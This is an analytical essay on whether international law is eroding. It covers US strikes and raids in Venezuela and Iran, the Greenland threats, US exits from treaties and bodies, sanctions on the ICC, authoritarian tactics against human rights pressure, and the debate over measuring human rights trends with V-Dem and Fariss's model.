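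Hathaway and Patrick count these seizures as violations of the ban on force and say the tribunal found them unlawful. But the ruling was narrower. The tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea and found that some of China's island-building broke the law of the sea, but it did not decide who owns the islands or whether China had used force unlawfully. The case is better evidence that a great power can ignore a court than that conquest has returned. The United States also ignored a court in the 1980s, in a case brought by Nicaragua.

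### American force at sea, in Venezuela and in Iran

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs. The Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would allow its forces to kill smugglers as enemy fighters. Kaye calls the strikes "starkly illegal" and writes that they killed unknown numbers of mostly unidentified people. Türk demanded that the strikes stop. The American argument depends on treating drug smuggling as war rather than crime. If there is no armed conflict, the ordinary rules of policing and the right to life apply, and the crews should have faced arrest and trial.

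On 3 January 2026 American commandos seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges. The raid raised questions under two rules, the ban on force and the immunity of a serving head of state from foreign courts. Waltz told the Security Council that it was a law enforcement operation, and the United States had not recognised Maduro as president for years. Neither point answers the objection to the use of force, since a state may not enforce its criminal law on another's territory without consent. Trump further weakened the law enforcement argument when he said, as Scientific American reported, that he would take control of Venezuela's oil. Brazil, Mexico, China and Russia condemned the raid, while Argentina's president welcomed it and many European governments avoided calling it illegal.

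The United States set a precedent when it invaded Panama in December 1989 and flew its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida for trial. The General Assembly condemned that invasion too.

The first American campaign against Iran, in June 2025, struck nuclear sites. The second, conducted jointly with Israel, began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within eight weeks of the United States seizing another head of state. The United States claimed self-defence both times, in the thin letters to the Security Council described earlier.

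No final settlement has ended the second campaign. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them an extendable 60 days to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that in early December talks had stalled, both sides were still exchanging strikes at a lower intensity, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and was still claiming attacks on shipping there. The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) reports that China and Russia have warned against renewed military action.

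The blockade raises its own legal problem, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports. Iranian attacks on merchant ships from countries outside the war are also hard to defend. The fighting has also damaged trust in negotiated agreements. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accuses the Americans of starting a war or breaking their own agreements every time Iran has negotiated with them. "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table", he said. Araghchi has obvious reasons to say so, but a government that believes this will ask for more than a signed agreement next time.

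The American operations involved regime change and strikes on weapons programmes, two areas where Hathaway and Patrick found the ban on the use of force already weak before 2025. They are therefore weaker evidence of a new collapse than the attempted conquest of Ukraine. But the ban's earlier weakness less easily explains how frequent the operations were and how poor the reasons given for them were.

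### Greenland: a threat with no legal claim

In 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force, said Canada would become the fifty-first state, and suggested the United States might own Gaza. Greenland is part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally. The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so a serious threat to take the island by force is already a breach.

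Trump argued that the United States needed Greenland for its security. A security need does not give a country legal title to territory, and in 1916 the United States had formally declared that it would not object to Danish control of the whole island. In January 2026 several European countries sent small military contingents to Greenland, and Trump threatened them with tariffs. A few days later, at Davos, he said he would not use force, and he then dropped the tariff threat.

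No land changed hands, and the allies' resistance probably helped. But Trump claimed no legal right to Greenland, whereas Russia invented an armed attack to justify its invasion, and the United States told the Security Council that the Maduro raid was law enforcement. If other leaders copied him, weaker states would have no legal argument to rebut, and the outcome would depend on how well they and their allies could resist. Switching from military threats to tariffs also moved the dispute into an area where the law protects weaker states much less.

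### How many borders are in danger?

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz is less alarmed about territorial conquest. His *Holding the World Together?* (2025) charts forcible transfers of territory between independent states from 1816 to 2025. These transfers fell after the Second World War, and later seizures more often involved small or remote places whose ownership was unclear. Ukraine stands out because Russia is taking large areas that other states recognise as Ukrainian.

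The two kinds of explanation for the decline in conquest lead to different forecasts. If states lost interest in land because industry and trade made it less valuable and modern war made it more costly to take, the decline should last. If the decline depended on the norm against conquest, American leadership, open trade and the spread of democracy, it may not last, because all four are under strain.

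Schultz then describes how conquest in one place could lead to conquest elsewhere. A conqueror may gain strength for its next war, and smaller states may join it to grab land of their own. Aggressors may also come to doubt that strong countries will defend weak ones. Finally, a successful war of conquest may make such wars respectable again. In one experiment he cites, Chinese respondents prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to regard force against Taiwan as morally justified. Each route has limits. Venezuela can infer little from American reluctance over Ukraine about whether the United States would protect Guyana, and a conqueror with narrow aims may stop once it has met them.

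Most governments have little to gain from disputing a settled border. When a border is agreed, people know whose police, taxes and courts apply, and investors can plan on it staying where it is. New territorial disputes are extremely rare between neighbours that have been at peace for two decades. Some regions also have a habit of leaving borders alone. No settled Latin American border came back into dispute during the Second World War, and African governments agreed early on to keep the colonial borders because they feared what would follow if anyone began to change them.

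Schultz estimates that in 2025, 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Another 6 per cent had settled one more recently, 7 per cent had an open dispute with no military action in the previous twenty years, and 7 per cent (24 pairs) had an open dispute with military action in that period. He concludes that violence could get worse along borders already in dispute, but that the most destabilising outcome, a widespread reopening of settled disputes, is also the least likely.

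This is a strong reply to the claim that conquest is returning, but a weak one to the broader claim that force is returning, because an air war on Iran or a raid on Caracas moves no border and would never appear in his chart. Greenland also fits his explanation poorly. He expects settled borders to fail where a country wants back land it has lost, as Russia did with Crimea. The United States never owned Greenland, so a powerful government can apparently come to want territory without having lost it.

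### Leaving by the rules

The United States notified the UN on 27 January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and the exit took effect exactly a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). The withdrawal complied fully with the treaty's exit clause. The United States is the only country to have left the agreement twice (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026).

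The United States met only one of the two conditions for its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO). Trump announced the withdrawal on his first day back in office, blaming the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, political influence from some members and unfair funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)* (2025). The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved a right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current year. It gave the year's notice but left in January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025.

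On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more bodies. The official text in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 non-UN organisations and 31 UN organisations. Most of these withdrawals are not treaty exits, although commentators often cite the total as a count of abandoned treaties. The law professor Jean Galbraith explains in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that many of the non-UN organisations are informal forums and most of the UN organisations are offices inside the UN. The one major treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the United States joined in 1992 and which is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. A few smaller bodies, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, are also based on their own treaties.

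The order was an instruction to government departments and did not itself end any membership. For UN entities, Trump defined withdrawal as ceasing to take part in or fund them "to the extent permitted by law". The United States left the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, in January. It gave notice that it was leaving the climate convention only on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the date of departure as 27 February 2027. The United States was therefore still legally a party to the convention in December 2026, although it had sent no delegation to that year's climate summit.

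In late September, after the order, the United States gave notice that it would leave GRECO, a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). By then it had also left the UN Human Rights Council.

The exits look smaller beside the commitments the United States has kept. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* shows that after the January order it remained committed to nearly all of its roughly 200 multilateral treaties. It had withdrawn from 22 of the 160 international organisations it funded in 2023, and those 22 had received 4 per cent of the money. Without the WHO and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, the share falls below 1 per cent. American officials also want more influence in UN bodies that set technical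 standards, where they compete with China, according to PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations*. Such selective membership is not new. Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* cites the book *Exit from International Organizations*, in which the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas argue that powerful states have long used exits and threats of exit.

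Jain (2026), in *Sixty-Six at Once*, accepts that international law allows a state to leave many bodies at once, as long as it follows the exit rules of each. He worries about the precedent, since the world's largest economy left on grounds of sovereignty without legal penalty. But exit had always been lawful, and other governments have not rushed to follow. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, counted 197 nations represented at the November summit in Turkey. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that American politicians who went there unofficially, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". A state that leaves lawfully can return, though a future president would have to rejoin the parent convention first.

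### Staying in without paying or appointing judges

Unpaid dues damage international organisations more than most of the exits do, and the United States is in breach of its duty to pay. The UN Charter obliges every member to pay its assessed share, which Jain puts at about 22 per cent of the regular budget for the United States. Because the United States is still a member, it cannot lawfully deduct the cost of the offices it dislikes. A member whose arrears reach two full years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the United States would keep its veto in the Security Council.

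US government funding commitments to the ten international organisations that receive the most from it, excluding NATO, fell from about $11.1 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development. Some of this funding was voluntary, and a government breaks no rule by ending voluntary funding.

The United States has disabled the World Trade Organization's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, while staying inside the organization's rules. The body used to hear appeals from panels that judge trade disputes. Every member must agree to a new judge's appointment, and the United States, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers, has blocked appointments under successive presidents. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. Panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the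 case there indefinitely. The European Union, China and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

### What could follow

Hathaway and Patrick describe three orders that could succeed the present one. In the first, regions manage their own conflicts, as the African Union already tries to do, though small states could be dominated by their strongest neighbour. In the second, which they call "illiberal internationalism", authoritarian governments keep the international institutions but use them to protect regimes instead of rights. In the third, groups of willing states address particular problems outside universal treaties, which is quicker but may weaken universal institutions. They think a mixture is most likely, with great powers dominating their own regions. They expect it to be more flexible than the present order, but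 less predictable and prone to periodic violence.

The substitute for the trade court already fits the third description, and the American raid on Venezuela fits the idea of a great power policing its own neighbourhood. Hathaway and Patrick doubt that anyone will replace the United States as the main enforcer of international law. China shows little willingness to take on the burden, and the European Union is divided and short of military strength. Hathaway and Patrick would like a coalition of "Friends of the Charter", led by middle powers from every region, and a General Assembly that speaks up more often about what counts as self-defence. Such a coalition would need governments willing to criticise the United States as well as Russia, and the muted European response to the Maduro raid suggests that many are unwilling.

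## Why is human rights law in particular said to be losing ground?

A government cannot usefully respond to another's human rights abuses by committing the same abuses, so human rights law depends more than most international law on governments' willingness to criticise one another. Political scientists in the 1990s therefore credited much of the progress on human rights to outside pressure. Many political scientists today think this pressure is failing, because authoritarian governments have learned to deflect it and the United States has largely stopped applying it.

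### How outside pressure was supposed to work

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out the "boomerang" model in 1998. Activists who fail to persuade their own government send evidence of its abuses to allies abroad. The allies lobby their own governments and international bodies, which then condemn the abusive government, cut its aid or delay something else it wants. The activists' demand thus returns to their government from abroad, with consequences for refusing it.

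The "spiral" model, which Sikkink published with Thomas Risse and Stephen Ropp a year later, describes what happens when activists keep this up for years. A repressive government begins by denying that outsiders have any right to judge it. If the pressure continues, it makes a few easy concessions, such as freeing well-known prisoners or signing a treaty. Its opponents at home can then organise more freely and cite the government's promise. Eventually the government may write the rules into its own law, and later its officials may follow them out of habit. The process can stall or reverse at any stage.

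The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is often cited as an example. Soviet bloc governments signed it largely to win acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, but it also contained promises on human rights. Although it was not binding, dissidents in Moscow and Prague set up groups to record breaches of those promises, and Western governments raised their reports at follow-up meetings. Many scholars think this helped weaken one-party rule, though economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms mattered too.

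This kind of pressure worked best in Latin America and in countries that were already fairly democratic. It achieved less in Africa and Southeast Asia, and seldom changed entrenched dictatorships. It depended on activists who could collect evidence, audiences who believed them, and powerful governments willing to penalize violators.

### Four ways to blunt the pressure

*Authoritarianism, Global Politics, and the Future of Human Rights* (Cordell and Dukalskis, 2025) argues that authoritarian governments now undermine all of these conditions. It dates the authoritarian resurgence from about 2012. Since then, autocracies have grown stronger and protected one another from criticism, so abuses do less harm to a government's standing. In the paper's classification, governments use repression and refutation to shield themselves from criticism, and re-engineering and replacement to change the institutions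 and ideas their critics rely on.

Repressive governments target the people who supply evidence of their abuses. After popular uprisings toppled rulers in Georgia and Ukraine in the early 2000s, authoritarian governments came to see foreign-funded organisations as a threat and copied one another's laws restricting them. Russia's 2012 law made groups that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity register as "foreign agents". In December 2021 its Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known human rights organisation, for breaking the rules on foreign agents. Governments also pursue critics who have fled abroad. In the cases from 2010 to 2019 that Cordell and Dukalskis cite, about 36 per cent of the targets were activists and 18 per cent were journalists.

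Refutation means discrediting the evidence and whoever presents it. When researchers and journalists reported the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region, Chinese state media and paid foreign influencers denied the reports and made accusations of their own. A government can also advertise progress on one right to distract from abuses of others. Cordell and Dukalskis call this "genderwashing" when the progress is on women's rights, and survey experiments suggest that such progress makes an autocracy look more respectful of rights in general.

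Xinjiang also provides the best-known case of re-engineering, in which autocracies use votes and procedure to make international bodies serve their own purposes. In July 2019, 22 mostly Western governments wrote to the president of the Human Rights Council to criticise the detentions. Within days, 37 other governments, including Russia, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, had signed a letter praising China's record. The letters had no formal effect, but they showed that China's supporters could outnumber its critics. In October 2022, after the UN human rights office had reported possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, the Council voted against even debating the report, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions.

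Replacement changes what people mean by "human rights". In March 2018 the Human Rights Council adopted China's resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions and only the United States against. The resolution stressed dialogue between governments and offered little to people trying to hold governments to account. Other arguments for redefining human rights put sovereignty, national security or economic development before free speech and fair trials.

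The charge of replacement fits some cases better than others. Economic and social rights are as much a part of human rights law as free speech is, and newly independent countries pressed for them long before China had much influence. A government may vote for a resolution on development because it wants development. The charge is stronger when a government cites development as a reason not to answer questions about its prisoners.

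The Xinjiang votes also complicate the claim that autocracies win because the United States is absent. The United States had left the Council by July 2019 and did not sign the letter critical of China. By October 2022 it had returned and helped bring the motion for a debate, but the motion still narrowly lost.

### What the United States has stopped providing

Cordell and Dukalskis accept that the United States supported dictators, abused people at home and joined only some human rights treaties. They argue that its money, information and diplomatic backing still made abuse riskier in other countries. Hakimi and Cogan make a similar argument about American support for international law in general.

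Funding for human rights work was the first thing to go. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, and ended most foreign assistance. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, lost funding for its work against cross-border repression and its support for dissidents. The UN human rights office is also short of money. Its head, Volker Türk, said in December 2025 that it had about $90 million less than it needed that year and had lost some 300 jobs. Even when the UN Human Rights Council votes for an investigation, the office's investigators still need money for staff and travel.

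The United States also now publishes less information about abuses abroad. For decades judges, journalists and members of Congress relied on the State Department's annual reports on human rights in other countries. The 2025 edition left out whole sections, including those on peaceful assembly and the harassment of human rights organisations, and often gave only one example of an abuse. Officials also singled out the drafts on El Salvador, Hungary and Saudi Arabia for political review before publication. Earlier editions had biases, but cuts on this scale make it easier for a government to deny that there is evidence against it.

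Human rights law has lost diplomatic backing most visibly at the Human Rights Council in Geneva. The United States left the Council in 2018, returned under President Biden and announced a second withdrawal in February 2025. The US term as an elected member had already ended, so in practice the withdrawal meant that it would stop taking part in the Council's work.

The United States then stopped cooperating with the Universal Periodic Review, which examines all 193 UN members. When no American delegation attended in November 2025, the Council moved the session to 10 November 2026, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a statement by a group of human rights organisations. The US did not attend that session either, and the State Department said "We give no credibility to the agency", according to ABC News' *The US to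 become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* (2026). A review cannot go ahead without the country concerned, and the UN has postponed its decision on how to respond until early 2027, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026) reports.

No other country has missed its review twice. Israel boycotted its session in January 2013 but attended one later that year. Nicaragua took part in its latest review but stayed away when the Council was due to adopt the results. The process has no penalties and depends on every government accepting the same treatment. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told reporters that if the leading global power "doesn't show up and doesn't even justify why, then you are in big trouble".

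Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls for other governments to impose consequences. It is hard to see what the Council itself could do to a country that has already left. The American Civil Liberties Union makes the more practical suggestion that Türk present an update on rights in the United States early in 2027, which would not require American cooperation.

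The United States remains bound by the treaties it has ratified, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, even if it misses a review. But other governments then lose one of their few chances to question American officials in public about deportations or the killing of suspected drug smugglers at sea.

### Sanctions on investigators and judges

The United States has also begun to punish people who investigate abuses. In July 2025 it imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the independent expert who reports to the UN on the Palestinian territories. Its main target is the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The court is separate from the International Court of Justice, although both sit in The Hague.

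Trump authorised sanctions on International Criminal Court officials in February 2025. By August 2026 they covered nine of the court's eighteen judges, including its president, Tomoko Akane, along with both deputy prosecutors and the former prosecutor, according to the court's statement, *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations* (2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. The Treasury also issued a 180-day licence for transactions the court needs to keep running, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), so the court's members have until early April 2027 to make progress on American demands. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to continue dismantling the court "piece by piece", AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports.

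The legal dispute is over whether the International Criminal Court can try people whose countries never joined it. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. The United States and Israel are not members, and they say the court has no authority over their citizens. The court says it can judge crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality, and it treats Palestine as a member.

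Ordinary criminal law works in much the same way, since a tourist who commits murder abroad cannot plead that his country never agreed to the local law. The objection is stronger for serving leaders, who traditionally have immunity from foreign courts. But American governments have not applied the objection consistently. President Biden called the court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin justified, although Russia is not a member either, and then called the warrant for Netanyahu outrageous.

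The sanctions have made the court's work harder without stopping it. Its members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and American visa restrictions on some delegations, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held* (2026). MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are suing the American government. Edelson's *'History will judge'* (2026) reports that eight American allies warned of serious consequences.

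Some of the court's members want to offer the United States concessions, while others want to fight back, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that all 125 members approved terms for diplomatic contacts with Washington on 7 December. If those contacts lead to limits on whom the court may prosecute, a powerful state that never joined the treaty will have changed how the treaty works for its members.

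### Human rights organisations as witnesses and campaigners

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International give some of the bleakest accounts of the state of human rights law. Both have a stake in the subject, because they collect much of the evidence that the boomerang model relies on, raise money from people who worry about abuses, and want governments to act. Their evidence may still be sound, but a list of one year's abuses cannot show a trend.

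In Human Rights Watch's World Report 2026, which covers more than 100 countries, the organisation's director, Philippe Bolopion, writes that the human rights system is in peril, under pressure from Trump and persistently undermined by China and Russia. He proposes an alliance of democracies that would vote together at the UN and offer trade and security deals conditional on respect for rights. In effect, these countries would take over the part the United States used to play in the boomerang model, though Bolopion admits that many of them are afraid to antagonise Washington and Beijing. Human Rights Watch overstates its case at times, for example by counting the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty, among the institutions central to protecting human rights.

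Amnesty's secretary general is angrier but less willing to give up on the system. *Secretary General Agnès Callamard's reflections on the state of human rights* blames "predators" such as Trump, Putin and Netanyahu, and the many governments that appeased them. But it rejects claims that the international order is dead and lists gains from 2025. European governments set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine, the Human Rights Council created an investigation into abuses in Afghanistan, and the International Criminal Court issued warrants for two Taliban leaders over the persecution of women.

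Some items on her list, such as an uprising against corruption in Nepal, have little to do with international law. Many of the others are new warrants and mandates that have yet to change anyone's behaviour. These are still evidence against a general collapse, because they show that governments were creating new ways to investigate abuses in the same year that the United States was attacking existing ones.

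### Why some reforms may outlast the pressure

Bush, Donno, Pevehouse and Schneider (2025) doubt that most autocracies will return to the open brutality of the Cold War, even though Western governments are pressing them less. Many autocrats first allowed multi-party elections, some independent media or more women in parliament to please foreign donors, and then found these reforms useful. Rulers can learn from elections where the opposition is strong, and elections give ambitious rivals a reason to work within the system. Reforms for women can win a ruler new supporters. Mass repression, by contrast, is expensive, can provoke protest, and strengthens security forces that may later threaten the ruler.

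Bush and her colleagues also argue that reforms create their own defenders. Citizens come to expect elections, and activists use treaty promises to make demands at home. Governments rarely leave treaties and international organisations, so activists can keep citing those promises. This is the later part of the spiral model, with less help from abroad.

They point to Zambia and Guatemala, where voters replaced increasingly repressive governments, and to Malaysia, where opposition parties that had competed in unfair elections for decades made breakthroughs in 2018 and 2022. They also cite an index of political violence on which autocracies still scored better in 2024 than in the 1980s, although the scores of the most closed regimes had recently worsened.

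Another of their examples is the Philippines, which handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, to the International Criminal Court in March 2025. The Philippines had left the court in 2019, but the court claims jurisdiction over killings committed while the country was a member. Duterte's family was feuding with his successor, so the arrest is doubtful evidence of respect for international justice. But it fits their theory rather well, because an old treaty commitment became useful in a domestic struggle.

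Russia is harder to explain because it kept elections and some independent media for two decades, then shut down nearly all independent media and detained thousands of protesters after invading Ukraine in 2022. Bush and her colleagues reply that autocrats usually turn to harsher repression when they are under acute pressure and civil society is already weak. That is plausible, but it means the reforms can fail when people most need them.

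International organisations may also hold on to liberal norms after their members lose interest. Lenz and Schmidtke (2025), in *Against the Tide*, tested this on 28 regional organisations, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Organization of American States. They read the opening parts of annual reports and summit communiqués from 1980 to 2019 and counted statements supporting democracy, human rights or the rule of law. The average number per organisation rose from 0.4 in 1985 to 3.3 in 1999, then stayed at around three. In 2019, 17 of the 28 organisations made at least as many such statements as in 2000. Statements that pointed to a specific action or institution declined slightly in the last decade of the study.

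Lenz and Schmidtke estimate that when autocracies' share of an organisation's combined economy rose by ten percentage points, statements tied to action fell by about a tenth. The effect was weaker in organisations with a liberal founding mandate, a secretary-general from a liberal country or liberal neighbouring organisations. They found no similar effect from nationalist populists in Western governments, but such governments accounted for less than 2 per cent of the organisations' economies on average, so the study was unlikely to detect one. It also ends before Trump's second term.

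Lenz and Schmidtke's findings are less reassuring for human rights than for democracy. For human rights alone, they found no clear sign that a liberal mandate protected an organisation's commitment against autocratic members. They also count economic rights as human rights. This is legally correct, but it means an organisation could keep the same score if it stopped mentioning political prisoners and talked about development instead, which Cordell and Dukalskis would call replacement.

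### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Bush and her colleagues disagree with Cordell and Dukalskis less than their conclusions suggest. Bush and her colleagues expect multi-party elections and women's rights to last best, because autocrats can tolerate them. They leave aside what would happen if China and Russia actively promoted an alternative, which Cordell and Dukalskis think is already happening. A government could keep its elections and its quota for women in parliament while closing every independent human rights group, and both forecasts would be right. Bush and her colleagues would count the quota as a reform that had survived, while Cordell and Dukalskis might call it genderwashing.

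The treatment of activists would be a better test. American aid cuts hit some countries much harder than others, so researchers can compare places where human rights groups relied heavily on American money with similar places where they did not. If arrests and closures increase more where groups lost the most money, outside support probably provided much of the protection activists had. If there is little difference, domestic politics probably matters more, as Bush and her colleagues argue. The comparison would take several years, since institutions can keep working for a while after they lose support.

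Lenz and Schmidtke's count would also be more useful if it continued past 2019 and separated civil liberties from economic rights. That would show whether regional organisations still defend the freedoms that Cordell and Dukalskis think are most at risk.

The Universal Periodic Review may give an earlier indication. ISHR notes that the Human Rights Council must soon decide when the next round will begin. Governments will then have to choose whether to attend or stay away, as the United States did. If autocracies keep attending, they presumably still see some benefit in appearing to accept scrutiny, even if they fill the list of speakers with friendly governments.

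## Do the measurements show rights and treaty-keeping getting worse?

People who argue about the decline of international law often merge three claims: that governments protect people's rights less well than before, that states keep their treaties less often, and that treaties used to change how governments behave. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a government can jail more journalists without leaving any treaty, and a state can fully keep a treaty that requires only what the state was already doing. Researchers have good data on people's rights and a fair number of studies of what treaties achieve, but much less evidence on whether states keep their treaties.

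### What V-Dem measures

The most widely used recent figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts, who rate matters such as torture by government agents or censorship of the press, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4. Some experts may rate more strictly than others, so a statistical model estimates how strictly each one uses the scale and produces a score with a margin of error. V-Dem combines these scores into indices that run from 0 to 1.

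V-Dem's main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, combines measures of free elections, the freedoms they depend on, checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. The index has fallen worldwide, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the fall depends heavily on how the countries are averaged.

| Weight given to each country | Peak of the world average | Fall from the peak to 2025 | Earlier year with a similar level |
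|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | more than 36% | none in the past 50 years |

Nord and her colleagues prefer to weight countries by population because they do not think progress in the Seychelles makes up for losses in India. That makes sense for describing how people live. Equal weighting is better suited to a question about international law, since India and the Seychelles each count as one party to a treaty. With equal weighting, the decline is a third as large, though it has been statistically significant since 2020.

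Liberal democracy also differs from human rights. V-Dem has a closer measure of human rights, which Our World in Data's *Human rights index* (2026) republishes. It covers freedom from torture, political killings and forced labour, as well as property rights and the freedoms of movement, religion, expression and association. It leaves out most economic and social rights, such as health and education, so it covers only some of the rights in human rights treaties.

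V-Dem's ratings show that freedom of expression and protection from torture have worsened in many countries. V-Dem counts a country as declining only if its score has dropped by a set minimum over ten years and the margins of error do not overlap. Between 2015 and 2025, freedom of expression declined in 44 countries and improved in 11. Between 1990 and 2000, it had improved in 52 and declined in five. Torture became substantially worse in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025, which put it for the first time among the twenty V-Dem indicators that declined in the most countries.

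These scores are still judgements, and experts who read every day about the advance of autocracy may start to score more harshly. The newest scores are also the least settled, because V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place in 2025 alone. Because the United States is so large, this fall pulls down the averages weighted by population and by size of economy, and later revisions could make it smaller or larger.

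### Why raw scores may hide progress

Older data on human rights come mainly from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Researchers read the reports and give each country a score. In one dataset, CIRI, a country scores 0 for frequent torture, 1 for some and 2 for none. Judging by scores like these, governments treated people about as badly in 2010 as in the late 1970s, even though human rights treaties and elections had spread widely in between.

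*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that this line looks flat only because the people who write the reports have become stricter. They look harder for abuse, have access to more places and more local organisations, and count more acts as abuse. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman treatment.

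Guatemala shows how much the reports have changed. The State Department's section on torture there was 329 words long in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's score in those years went from frequent torture to some torture and back to frequent. Guatemala therefore has the same score for 2001, five years after its civil war ended, as for 1981, when its army was massacring villagers.

To correct for this, Fariss needed a measure that stays consistent over time, so he used five datasets that record whether a government carried out genocide, mass killings or political executions in a given year. Such events are harder to miss than torture in a police cell. Researchers also revise these records when historians or truth commissions find new evidence, while old Amnesty reports stay as they were written.

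Fariss's model treats a country's true respect for rights in a given year as a hidden quantity, θ. The chance that a country receives the worst score on a measure is F(α − βθ), where F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The threshold α is higher when the standard is stricter, and β describes how closely the measure follows true respect. He keeps α fixed for the records of mass killing but lets it change from year to year for scores based on the annual reports.

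For example, suppose 100 countries all have the same θ, and β is 1 for both measures.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with the worst score for torture | 50 | 50 |
| Countries with a mass killing | 12 | 5 |

Suppose the threshold for mass killing is fixed at −2. In year one, a θ of 0 gives F(−2), or 12 per cent. The fall to 5 per cent in year two means that θ must have risen to 1, since F(−3) is 5 per cent. If the threshold for torture had stayed at 0, this rise would have left only 27 countries with the worst torture score, because F(−1) is 27 per cent. There are still 50, so in the model, the threshold for torture must have risen from 0 to 1. The torture scores stayed the same because stricter reports offset the improvement in conduct.

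Fariss did this for thirteen measures at once, covering 1949 to 2010. He found that respect for rights worsened until the late 1970s and then improved. The version with moving thresholds also fits the data better than one with fixed thresholds, scoring 53,706 against 55,027 on a measure where lower is better and a gap of even 10 is substantial. The standard for political imprisonment hardly moved, which is reassuring because Amnesty had concentrated on political prisoners from the start and so had less room to become stricter about them.

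In this example, the method's conclusion about torture comes from data on mass killing, which is its weak point. If governments gave up massacres but went on torturing as before, the model would treat the unchanged torture scores as a sign of stricter reporting. David Cingranelli, a co-creator of CIRI, and Mikhail Filippov raised a related objection in 2018. According to PoliSciData's summary of their work, *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality*, they replaced the real data on common abuses such as torture with random numbers and still got Fariss's upward trend. The trend disappeared when they gave every kind of abuse equal influence.

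It therefore seems safe to say that governments carried out fewer mass killings in 2010 than in the late 1970s. It is much less certain that they also tortured fewer people.

### What has happened since 2010

Fariss and his colleagues later extended the scores, and the version in Our World in Data's *Physical Integrity Rights Score* (2022) covers 1946 to 2019. The data end before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the American cuts to human rights funding, so they cannot be used to test most of the recent claims of collapse. In measures of this kind, most of the improvement came in the 1990s and early 2000s.

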